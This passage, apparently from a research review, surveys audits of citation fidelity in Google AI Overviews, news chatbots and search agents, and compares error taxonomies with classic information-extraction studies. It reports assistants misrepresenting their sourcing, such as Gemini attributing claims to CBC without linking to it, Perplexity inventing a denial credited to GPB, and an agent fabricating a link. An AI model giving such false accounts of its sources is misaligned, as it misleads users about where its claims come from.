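A third audit gives a still higher rate. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, researchers at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with physician-written marking schemes. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

The researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements and could check about half of them against their cited pages. HallOumi, the public predecessor of Oumi's checker, found support for 47.1%. For example, one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages recommended that.

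However, HallOumi was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders marked 67% as supported, while HallOumi marked only 54%. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 56.7% of the statements had support, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims to which Google attached no link. Overviews with no links were most common for high-risk questions, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

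| Audit | Queries | What the checker read | Claims without support | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all linked pages | 11% | 58% |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | Linked passages only | 33% | 52–61% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Health conversations | Pages cited for the statement | 53%, or 43% after correction | Not reported |

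Subject matter can't explain the spread in support rates, since health was the best category for Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported, though they had only 74 health overviews. The length and difficulty of the questions probably matter more. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described a particular patient, and few web pages will cover that exact combination of symptoms and circumstances. Within the health audit, the support rate fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

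How an audit matches claims to pages may matter just as much. The health audit required each statement to be supported by the pages Google had cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page linked from the overview. A true statement with the wrong link beside it, a source misattribution, therefore fails the health audit but passes Xu and colleagues' check. Neither study reports how often this happened.

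### News answers and missing sources

The main audits of news answers are older and cover chatbots instead of AI Overviews. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%, significant accuracy problems in 20%, and at least one significant problem in 45%.

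The 31% includes answers that gave no sources, so it is broader than a rate of source misattribution. Much of it comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average is 18%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to a broadcaster or other source without a link that confirmed it. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent fires in Los Angeles had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC.

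The audit's design may have encouraged this. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini named the requested sources without actually using them. Few ordinary users would add such a request. The raters also worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were using, so they knew the material well but had a stake in the result.

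A classic extractor could hardly produce some of the misattributions. When Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. An extractor that finds no evidence for a relation normally outputs nothing. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that give an impression of research but do not support the claim.

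The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. Between the two studies, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem of any type fell from 51% to 37%.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an earlier study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested only attribution. In early 2025, the center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original article among the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to error pages.

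Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so the Tow Center did not expect every answer to be right, but it did expect the tools to indicate when they could not find an article. In 200 answers, ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt, and the Tow Center ran each query only once. The test therefore shows how badly attribution could fail in early 2025, but it can't provide an error rate for everyday questions or for current models.

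In January 2026 the Tow Center turned to a different failure: chatbots that can search the web sometimes don't. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) cites a test by *Wired* in which some chatbots gave wildly wrong answers about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, just after it happened. The audits of AI Overviews are better evidence of how citation quality changed during 2026.

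### Good sources and faithful claims

Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the quality of an AI Overview's sources and the fidelity of its claims, which suggests that Google would not reduce unsupported claims much by choosing better websites. They measured source quality with a credibility score for news domains that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. The score runs from 0 to 1; Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Domains in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for those on the first page of ordinary results. The correlation was about 0.045. Squaring this gives 0.002, so differences in source quality would account for about 0.2% of the variation in fidelity.

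Fidelity measures how well a claim matches the page it cites, regardless of the page's quality. A model can misread a Reuters article or repeat a blog post accurately. The Goldsboro and Yo-Yo Ma answers were wrong even though the pages they cited were reliable.

The correlation may still understate the connection. The scores apply to whole domains rather than individual pages, and about 40% of the links had no score. The program also never read the social media pages, many of which would have scored at the bottom of the scale. Choosing more reputable websites would probably not, by itself, remove many unsupported claims.

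Even the finding that Google's AI answers use better sources than its ordinary search depends on how source quality is measured. The Northwestern researchers scored individual health pages on six criteria, such as whether they named their authors and disclosed their funding. The pages that the AI answers cited scored slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of the six.

### Supported claims that are false, and unsupported ones that are true

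A claim can pass all these checks and still be false. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself in first place. A day later, according to The Star, Google named him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited the championship. An audit like that of Xu and colleagues would label this claim "clear", and would give the same label to the fraudster's supposed career with the 49ers. Machine-written pages may make such errors more common. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector classed about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. The survey warns of a loop in which engines cite synthetic text.

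Unsupported claims are often true, too. More than half of the overviews with correct answers in Oumi's audit contained at least one unsupported claim. Oumi checked the accuracy of only the answer to the question, but many of the additional claims were presumably true. Its data suggest some connection between support and truth, since about 68% of claims were supported in overviews with the right answer, compared with about half in those with a wrong answer.

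The health audit found no such connection. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' marking schemes, and these scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the share of supported statements. Overviews without links scored about as well as the rest, 40.4% against 39.2%. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer largely from what it learned in training, or that Google's system may write the answer first and then look for matching links. They also mention that the web pages may be out of date.

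Measurement error could also hide a real connection. The researchers could check only three or four statements in an average overview, with a tool that disagreed with human coders on 19% of them, so each overview's support score was very rough. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was still only 0.06. To find out whether Gemini relies on the pages at all, one would have to compare its answers with and without search.

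Checking claims against cited pages also misses anything the answer omits. The physicians' scoring schemes listed what a good reply should contain, and the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even within accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points, and false or misleading statements for only 11%. Under Xu and colleagues' method, an overview that accurately repeats its sources would get full marks even if it left out a symptom that requires going to hospital.

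## Studies that sort wrong answers by cause

The audits of cited pages show how often claims lack support, but seldom why. The search may have missed the right page, or the model may have misread a page it had. Several research groups have collected wrong answers and sorted them by cause. Some test commercial products from outside, while others build their own systems and record every step.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

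In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per language a day, each about a specific detail such as a date, a number or a place. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

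The chatbots chose the right option 88.1% of the time, with scores from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight classes by majority vote.

| Class | Errors | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little. |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | The chatbot used a page on the right topic that reports different details. |
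| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | The chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in a form that scored as wrong. |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | The chatbot put its own reasoning or prior beliefs above the pages it found. |
| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | The chatbot found the right page but misread it. |
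| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | The chatbot mixed up times or gave outdated information. |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | The chatbot dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as "proposed" as opposed to "enacted". |

The first two classes make up 71.5% of the errors. The researchers conclude that chatbots err mostly because they fail to find the right source, and that they almost always extract the right answer once they have it. When the researchers turned web search off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots clearly depend on search, but this experiment can't show which step fails when search is on.

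Answer-formatting errors result largely from the test format. When GPT-5 was asked which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence service, it chose the letter for the Ministry of External Affairs but then explained that the answer was the Cabinet Secretariat, so someone reading the explanation would have learned the right answer.

Entity misbinding, the class closest to entity conflation, looks rare, with 67 cases, or about 0.5% of all answers. The multiple-choice format probably keeps many more from appearing, because each question already names the person or event and the options supply only a value. A chatbot that picks one of five dates cannot add a false husband or somebody else's conviction, as an AI Overview can.

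Some mix-ups may also have been placed in other classes. A Russian question concerned the military roles listed in the contract of Nihad Ganiyev, an Azerbaijani fighting for Russia. GPT-5 found a report about a Nihad Rzayev, treated the surnames as variants of one name, and gave the roles from that report, which differed from the BBC's. This is entity conflation if the two are different men, and source divergence if they are one man whose roles the two news outlets report differently. Suzgun and colleagues list the case among their examples of retrieval and grounding failures, without a more specific label.

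The sorting is uncertain. All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. In the remaining 141 cases they all disagreed, and a fixed order of priority determined the label. There were twice as many of these cases as entity misbindings, so a different order could have changed the sizes of the smaller classes considerably. One judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the chatbots tested. The researchers did not compare the labels with human judgements, and they describe the counts as approximate.

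The classes also cover only multiple-choice errors. On one day in April, the researchers asked their questions both with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without, so the error rate more than doubled when the options were removed. Errors in free answers, which are what people normally get from a chatbot, may have a different mix of causes.

### The right topic with different details

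Suzgun and colleagues call the answers that result from source divergence "smart wrong". Their main example is a Hindi question about what share of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime reports give 10–12% for a different period and a differently defined group. GPT-5 answered 10%, one of the five options, and cited a page for it.

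The question did not mention the BBC or specify a year, so ten per cent may be a reasonable answer. The study did not establish which figure is more accurate. Slot-filling assessors would have accepted ten per cent if the cited page gave that figure. Both figures would satisfy a type constraint, since both are percentages.

The researchers distinguish three forms of source divergence:

- In cross-lingual substitution, the chatbot answers a question in one language from a page in another, as with the mariners.
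- In a scope mismatch, the page covers a wider or narrower group than the question, for example crude oil imports where the question concerns all imports.
- In quote-attribution displacement, the chatbot can't find what a particular speaker said and reconstructs an answer from general knowledge of the subject.

The first form helps explain why every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. However, all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language.

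Language does not explain every error a chatbot made when it relied on English pages. BBC Afrique reported that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered a land grant of 2.02 hectares from 1813. Grok 4 used only English sources, which gave this grant as five acres. It found both this grant and a later one of 350 acres, but chose the later one. In extraction terms, it filled the slot from the wrong grant.

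Using a single news organisation as the answer key is also a problem because the BBC can be wrong or imprecise. It reported an audience of 125 million for Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, but noted that the game had averaged 124.9 million viewers and that some sources gave 128.2 million for the show. If those figures are right, the BBC reported the game's audience as the show's, so the conflation was in the answer key. The BBC also gave the average audience of *Dawson's Creek* as "about six million". Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and lost the point for choosing five million.

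Some chatbots may also have been unable to use the BBC's pages, because the BBC restricts automated visitors and has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its content without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did and GPT-5 almost never did. If a company respects such restrictions, its chatbot will show some source divergence that better reading or ranking would not remove.

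### Questions that contain a false premise

In both German court cases, the search query already contained the accusation. Suzgun and colleagues tested something similar by building mistakes into 100 questions from four days of US and Canadian news. They also added a sixth answer option, such as "Insufficient information to answer".

One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative programme for the US government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53% but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that matches the number but not the source chooses 53%. This error is source misattribution, except that the user supplies the wrong source. A type constraint can't detect it because both are organisations that publish such figures.

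Another question asked who made up the group of six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One option, "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", matched the article exactly, but the article was describing the nine victims. Adding up the people in each option would have exposed the mistake, because all five descriptive options list nine people, not six.

| Chatbot | Right answers to altered questions | False premises detected |
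|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

These four scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions from the same days. GPT-5's 19% is close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

Noticing a mistake in the question and getting the answer right were partly separate abilities. Grok 4 often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, while Claude often pointed it out and then chose a wrong option. Claude's warning would still help the user in a normal conversation, so the detection rates may matter more than the scores for everyday use.

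A third example shows how strict the scoring was. The altered question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr." and cited pages about the son. It did not confuse the two men's names, but it did not challenge the false report of the son's death, and it chose an option without "Jr." The expected answer was "None of the above".

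The researchers describe the test as suggestive because it used one language, a few days of news and mistakes written for the test. Still, it supports the suspicion that an answer engine can accept an accusation because the query contains it. GPT-5 missed 64% of the false premises, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting them, missed 20%.

### Sixteen types of error in an open pipeline

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built their own system so that they could inspect every step. ("Retrieval-augmented generation" means having a language model write from retrieved text, as answer engines do.) The system searches a fixed collection of documents on subjects such as finance, law and medicine instead of the web, and works in four stages:

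1. Chunking cuts the documents into passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a small overlap between neighbours.
2. Retrieval selects the eight passages most similar to the question.
3. Reranking has a second model reorder these passages and keep the best five.
4. Generation has Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, write an answer from the five passages.

The researchers defined sixteen error types across these stages. An automatic check classed 832 of 3,108 English answers as wrong. The researchers examined 406 of these themselves, confirmed 377 as errors, and assigned each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. A program based on the language model GPT-4o mini also sorted the same errors.

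| Stage | Error types | Errors, sorted by people | Errors, sorted by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking, underchunking, context mismatch | 77 (20%) | 83 (22%) |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval, low relevance, semantic drift | 161 (43%) | 127 (34%) |
| Reranking | Low recall, low precision | 46 (12%) | 45 (12%) |
| Generation | Misinterpretation, fabricated content, abstention failure, incomplete answer, numerical error, chronological inconsistency, contextual misalignment, parametric overreliance | 93 (25%) | 122 (32%) |

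"Semantic drift" here means that the search matches the keywords of a question but misses its intent. In information extraction, the same term means that a self-training system gradually becomes less accurate by learning from its own mistakes.

The question "Why is the Philippines typhoon prone?" led to a context mismatch. The passage with the answer said that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form, but the name "Philippines" was in the previous passage. The retriever therefore ranked the passage with the answer too low, and the model gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography. An extraction researcher would recognise this as a coreference problem. The system split the text before working out what "the country" referred to.

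In one reranking error, the system had to compare the prison sentences of two defendants, H. Price and G. Torres. Retrieval found the passage that gave Price eight years, but the reranker dropped it. The model's answer then gave Torres's four years as the longer sentence, while also stating that the model had no sentence for Price. This was also a mistake, because the model should have declined to compare the two, but the case counts as a reranking error because the researchers record the earliest fault.

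An example of what the scheme calls misinterpretation involves two other defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz. Asked for each defendant's sentence, the model gave Ward's correctly, but for Ruiz it reported a right to appeal "this judgment" within 30 days instead of the five-year sentence. According to Leung and colleagues, the model treated facts about two defendants as related and combined them. This resembles entity conflation, but the scheme has no class for it, so its figures don't measure how common such errors are.

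Abstention failures occur when a model answers a question that its documents do not answer. In one example, a model was asked how much Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. Its documents did not include this information, but it replied that the company had raised nothing that month. Perplexity made the same kind of error when it found nothing from a Georgian broadcaster about Elon Musk's gesture but reported a denial.

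The program and the researchers agreed on the stage in 57.8% of cases and on the exact type in 40.3%. The program attributed more errors to the language model than the researchers did, and fewer to retrieval. When GPT-4o mini was instead given all the information and simply asked to pick one of the sixteen types, its agreement with the researchers on the stage fell to 41.1%.

The documents also affected the result. On questions about Wikipedia articles already split into self-contained passages, the program traced 76% of errors to generation and none to chunking. An error profile from one collection therefore can't be applied to the open web, where pages vary much more in length and structure.

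The diagnosis was still useful. After the researchers changed how the system split documents and gave the model more passages, the program counted 534 errors, down from 832. Most of the reduction came in the stages they had changed, while misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164. This suggests that many of the original errors did begin before the model started writing.

### Failures in long searches

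Search agents work for longer than an ordinary answer engine, often running dozens of searches to identify something from scattered clues. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, gave eight such agents questions from five difficult benchmarks. Of the 3,288 runs that ended with a gradable answer, 1,674 were wrong, and the researchers analyzed 1,243 of these. A language model suggested where each run had gone wrong, then one of four annotators identified the earliest decisive error and assigned it to one of six classes.

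| Class | Errors | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 338 | 27.2% | The agent settled on a candidate too early, or compared candidates badly. |
| Search coverage gap | 284 | 22.8% | The agent never looked for the decisive evidence. |
| Constraint neglect | 238 | 19.1% | The agent accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question. |
| Unverified source reliance | 205 | 16.5% | The agent trusted a source without checking it. |
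| Entity-relation misbinding | 141 | 11.3% | The agent attached a fact to the wrong entity, relation, role or time. |
| Unsupported answer | 37 | 3.0% | The agent's answer had no support, and no other class explained why. |

The clearest case of constraint neglect is a mathematical question. It asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any positive cube that is the sum of two positive cubes. The agent answered 1729, which has the second property but not the first:

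$$1729 = 1^3 + 12^3 = 9^3 + 10^3, \qquad 12^3 = 1728$$

In its first step, the agent wrote that 1729 was not a cube and so could not be the answer. It later decided that quizzes often use "cube number" loosely and returned to 1729. The error therefore did not come from missing information. A type constraint requiring a perfect cube would have rejected the answer, but few conditions in ordinary questions are so easy for a program to check.

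Entity-relation misbinding covers entity conflation and relation conflation, such as merging two people of the same name, giving one organisation's attribute to another, reversing a relation or combining facts about different candidates. Liang and colleagues do not count these separately. Their total of 11.3% is two and a half times the 4.5% for entity misbinding in the news study. One would expect a higher figure, since the class is broader and long searches bring up more candidates to confuse. Both figures are shares of wrong answers, not of all answers, and the benchmarks were chosen for their difficulty.

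Unverified source reliance can start with a single snippet. One question described a person through several clues, including trolling on social media. The agent Kimi-K2.6 found a snippet from a crossword-solving site that seemed to describe a South Sudanese economist with the same history. It limited its next searches to South Sudanese economists and answered with one of them, who was the wrong person.

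Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures, which seems to contradict the news study. In a quarter of the failed runs, the right answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved. Coverage gaps made up 29–33% of failures among the agents that searched least and 16–19% among those that searched most. Failures among the heavier searchers more often came from mishandling candidates or neglecting conditions.

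Much of the contradiction comes from the definitions. Suzgun and colleagues count source divergence as a retrieval problem, although the chatbot found a relevant page. Excluding source divergence, their share of retrieval failures is 38.8%, much closer to the 22.8% for coverage gaps. Liang and colleagues discarded runs in which the search tool returned nothing or every promising page was unreachable, because no decision by the agent had caused the failure. In the news study, these runs would have counted as retrieval failures.

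The printed examples from the news study fit the agents' pattern better than its totals do. In at least four of the twelve wrong answers to ordinary questions, the chatbot's text contains the BBC's answer, but the chatbot chose a different one. For example, Claude found two sources that put the budget of the television series *Heated Rivalry* at less than five million Canadian dollars per episode, as the BBC did. It answered 3.6 million Canadian dollars because another source gave the same budget in US dollars, as "$3.6 million". The twelve examples were chosen as illustrations, so they can't establish how often this happens.

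### Attribution errors in research agents

Unlike these three schemes, *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, has a class for links that fail to support the answer. Human annotators labelled the errors of five AI systems and of human participants on 30 of the tasks, and an answer could have several labels. Besides incomplete answers and answers that violated the task's conditions, they recorded three kinds of attribution error.

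An invalid attribution is a link that is dead or made up. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research invented an Amazon link without visiting Amazon. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser as a person would, visited the right page about a fellowship but gave an address that differed from the real one by a few words. Operator's search had worked, but the model made an error when it had to reproduce the address at the end of a long run.

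A missing attribution is a claim with no source. The researchers suggest that models with a lot of stored knowledge sometimes answer from memory instead of searching.

The third kind, an unsupported answer, comes in two forms. In a synthesis error, the system cites the right page but misstates its content, such as a product's price. In a retrieval error, the system cites an irrelevant page, though the claim may still be true. The distinction matters for source misattribution because checking whether a link is relevant does not show whether the claim is true.

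The human participants made some of the same mistakes. Their most common error was giving an answer that broke a condition of the question. For example, one listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as a US institution. OpenAI's Deep Research broke conditions less often than the participants did.

Judging whether a page supports a statement is far easier than finding the cause of an error. In *Mind2Web 2*, automatic judges made 720 checks of individual criteria, including whether a cited page backed a statement, and got seven wrong. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the best automatic auditor, which used GPT-5.5, matched the human annotator's choice of cause in 54.8% of cases. It was given the whole run but not the right answer.

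### Which classes recur

The four schemes have different names for some of the same failures.

| Failure | Suzgun and colleagues | Leung and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | *Mind2Web 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system never finds the evidence | Retrieval failure | Missed retrieval | Search coverage gap | Information not found |
| A fact goes to the wrong person or thing | Entity misbinding | No class of its own | Entity-relation misbinding | No class of its own |
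| The answer breaks a condition | Partly qualifier binding | Partly contextual misalignment | Constraint neglect | Criteria violation |
| The model relies on its own knowledge or reasoning | Inference override | Parametric overreliance | Partly unsupported answer | Partly missing attribution |
| The link does not support the claim | No class of its own | No class of its own | No class of its own | Invalid attribution, unsupported answer |

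Every scheme includes missing evidence and, in some form, neglect of a condition. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also has a class called "restriction neglect". Only two of the four schemes have a class for entity conflation, though the Ward and Ruiz answer shows that it also happens where a scheme has no class for it. An engineer who read only Leung and colleagues' totals would not know to look for this error.

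The size of a class depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the others. Liang and colleagues began with many detailed labels, then merged them because they overlapped. Candidate mismanagement combines settling too early, rejecting a good candidate, failing to update and failing to decide. It is at the top of the table partly because of this merger.

The results also depend on the rule for choosing one cause. Recording the earliest fault attributes more errors to search, because search comes before writing. The Price and Torres answer would count as a generation error instead of a reranking error if the researchers recorded the last chance to avoid the error. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, avoid part of this problem by recording the stage of work separately from the fault. They divided 2,790 runs of research agents into short segments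 and labelled each faulty segment by both stage and fault. Retrieval was frequent but seldom harmful, while decisions and final answers had much higher error rates.

The mix of first errors also varied by model. GPT-5's first errors most often involved evidence and Gemini 2.5 Pro's most often involved conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's were more evenly spread. So no single breakdown is likely to hold for all answer engines.

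Wang and colleagues also found at least one faulty step in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. Studies that collect only wrong answers miss these faults, just as checking only whether a claim is true misses a useless link attached to it.

### What an outsider cannot see

Someone testing a commercial answer engine usually can't see its search queries, the pages it rejected or the passages it gave the model. Even the links can be uninformative. In the news study, for example, the Gemini models returned redirect addresses that the researchers' program couldn't trace to the original pages.

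To an outside observer, the vague answer about typhoons in the Philippines would look like the result of a failed search or a poor summary. Leung and colleagues could trace it to a cut between two sentences because they had both passages and their rankings. The missing sentence for H. Price would suggest that the system never found the page, although retrieval had found it and the reranker had dropped it. Each fault needs a different remedy, but an outside study could label all three kinds "retrieval failure".

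Suzgun and colleagues concede that their classes do not cleanly separate the search system's errors from the language model's, since the model may write the search queries and choose among the results. If a chatbot searches in English for the answer to a Hindi question, the model causes what looks like a search error. Google and the other operators could diagnose errors more precisely from their own records.

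Liang and colleagues studied only models that anyone can download and that show their reasoning, because they considered the reasoning necessary for finding the decisive error. However, earlier research that Suzgun and colleagues cite found that written reasoning may not reflect the real basis of a model's answer. Some errors also can't be found even in a complete record. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* has a separate category for runs in which the analysis detected no error at any step, yet the agent gave a made-up answer.

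## What went wrong in classic extraction systems

Researchers in information extraction have had better records to work with. The organisers of the field's evaluations supplied the texts and answer keys, and often kept each system's output. NIST, the US standards institute, still distributes output from 1992 systems. *Automatic Error Analysis for Document-level Information Extraction* (Das, Du and colleagues, 2022) could therefore compare the errors of those systems with the errors of modern ones.

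### The official evaluations

The first large evaluations were the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC). In 1991 and 1992, systems had to fill in a template for each event of a certain kind in a document. The 1992 documents were news reports about terrorism in Latin America, and the templates had roles such as perpetrator, target, victim and weapon. The facts about one attack could be scattered across a report and mixed with facts about another. About 45% of the reports described no relevant incident, and for those the correct output was no template.

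The later Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) evaluations set a narrower relation task, in which one sentence had to mention both arguments explicitly. The organisers of both MUC and ACE chose the documents by hand and generally avoided those whose page layout carried crucial information.

Slot filling dropped most of these restrictions. It began in 2009 as part of Knowledge Base Population (KBP), a track of NIST's Text Analysis Conference (TAC). In 2010 the systems received 100 names and 1.7 million news articles and web posts, and the evidence for an answer could be anywhere in those documents. The best system of 2013 reached an F1 of 37.3%, according to Surdeanu, and the median was 15.7%. Human annotators reached 68.5%.

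### Systems of 1992 and their neural successors

Das and colleagues wrote a program that pairs each template from a system with the correct template it fits best. It then edits the system's version step by step until the two match. Every edit corresponds to an error. If the program has to move a name from "victim" to "perpetrator", for example, the system had put it in the wrong role. There are thirteen error types, four of which are combinations of another error with a wrongly cut phrase. The other nine are:

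| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Span error | "enrique ruiz, retired" instead of "enrique ruiz" |
| Duplicate filler | "store" and "electrical appliance store" as two targets, though they are the same shop |
| Spurious filler | A victim whom no correct template mentions |
| Missing filler | No target, though the report names a garrison |
| Incorrect role | A perpetrator listed as a victim |
| Wrong template | A bus listed as the target of the wrong attack |
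| Wrong template and role | A victim of one attack listed as the weapon in another |
| Spurious template | An incident that is not in the answer key |
| Missing template | No template for an incident that is in the key |

Duplicate fillers are coreference failures. Wrong-template errors resemble entity conflation, but the system mixes up two events instead of two people.

The researchers ran the program on four systems from 1992, which were largely hand-crafted, and on two neural systems.

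| System | Year | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE NLToolset | 1992 | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| UMass CIRCUS | 1992 | 48.6% | 39.0% | 43.3% |
| SRI FASTUS | 1992 | 48.5% | 38.4% | 42.9% |
| NYU PROTEUS | 1992 | 34.2% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| GTT | 2021 | 63.2% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| DyGIE++ | 2019 | 61.9% | 36.3% | 45.8% |

The best system of 1992 beat both neural systems because it found more of the answers. Omissions were the main source of error for both old and new systems. The neural systems missed more fillers and templates than the 1992 systems did, but they produced fewer spurious ones. The 1992 systems had avoided some omissions by filling in too many templates.

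The old systems made larger span errors than the neural systems. They often copied a whole clause when they needed only a name or a short phrase, while the neural systems were usually off by a few words. Some of the old span errors may be the annotators' fault, since it is debatable whether "maoist shining path group" is a worse answer than "shining path".

The neural systems put fillers in the wrong role more often than the old ones, though none of the six did so very often. Relation conflation may be more common between relations that are much harder to tell apart than perpetrator and victim, such as employee and member.

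The comparison is limited because both neural systems used BERT, a 2018 language model that could process at most 512 tokens at once. The average report had 362 tokens, but the longest had 1,695, so the systems may have missed some answers because they never processed the text containing them. Today's language models are far larger, and their performance can't be predicted from these scores.

### Answers that every system missed

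Min and Grishman also studied omissions in *Challenges in the Knowledge Base Population Slot Filling Task* (2012). They collected the 140 answers that human annotators had found in the 2010 evaluation but no participating system had returned. For each one, they read the source article and judged what had probably stopped the systems from finding it.

The most common obstacle was inference. One article said that members of the National Christmas Tree Association compete for a place in a national contest, and that River Ridge Tree Farms had won it. The annotators concluded that River Ridge was a member. To reach the same answer, a system would have to extract several relations that were not on the list of slots and apply the common-sense rule that a winner must have taken part.

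Coreference came second, with 30 cases. In 19 of them, the text used a descriptive noun for something it had named elsewhere. For example, an article about the alleged prostitution business Pamela Martin and Associates later called it "the operation". Most of the other cases involved difficult pronouns.

Name recognition came third. The KBP collection covered so many subjects that a tagger had to recognise *I'm a Celebrity, Get Me Out of Here* as the name of a television show.

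Extracting relations stated within a single sentence accounted for only about 10% of the failures, although researchers had studied this problem more than any other. Another 8.5% came from facts that a sentence leaves implicit. For example, one article named Samsung and its chairman, then listed a "vice chairman" and a "senior group executive" without repeating the company's name.

The annotators made mistakes too, in about 6% of cases. An article about the lender Ownit Mortgage Solutions said that its creator had built it from a small company bought in 2003. The annotators gave 2003 as the year Ownit was founded, conflating the purchase with the founding. In another 10% of cases, the guidelines were unclear about what the slot meant.

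About 39% of the answers had two obstacles and 13% had three, so removing one obstacle would often not have been enough. Min and Grishman could not look inside the systems, so the causes they give are informed guesses. They also studied only the hardest answers, those that everyone missed.

### Where the pipeline loses answers

Pink, Nothman and Curran (2014), in *Analysing recall loss in named entity slot filling*, measured how many correct answers are lost to the usual filters of a slot-filling pipeline. They started from the documents known to contain answers, applied the filters, and counted how many of 535 correct answers from the 2011 evaluation, all of them names, were left among the candidates.

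| Candidates kept | Correct answers left | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
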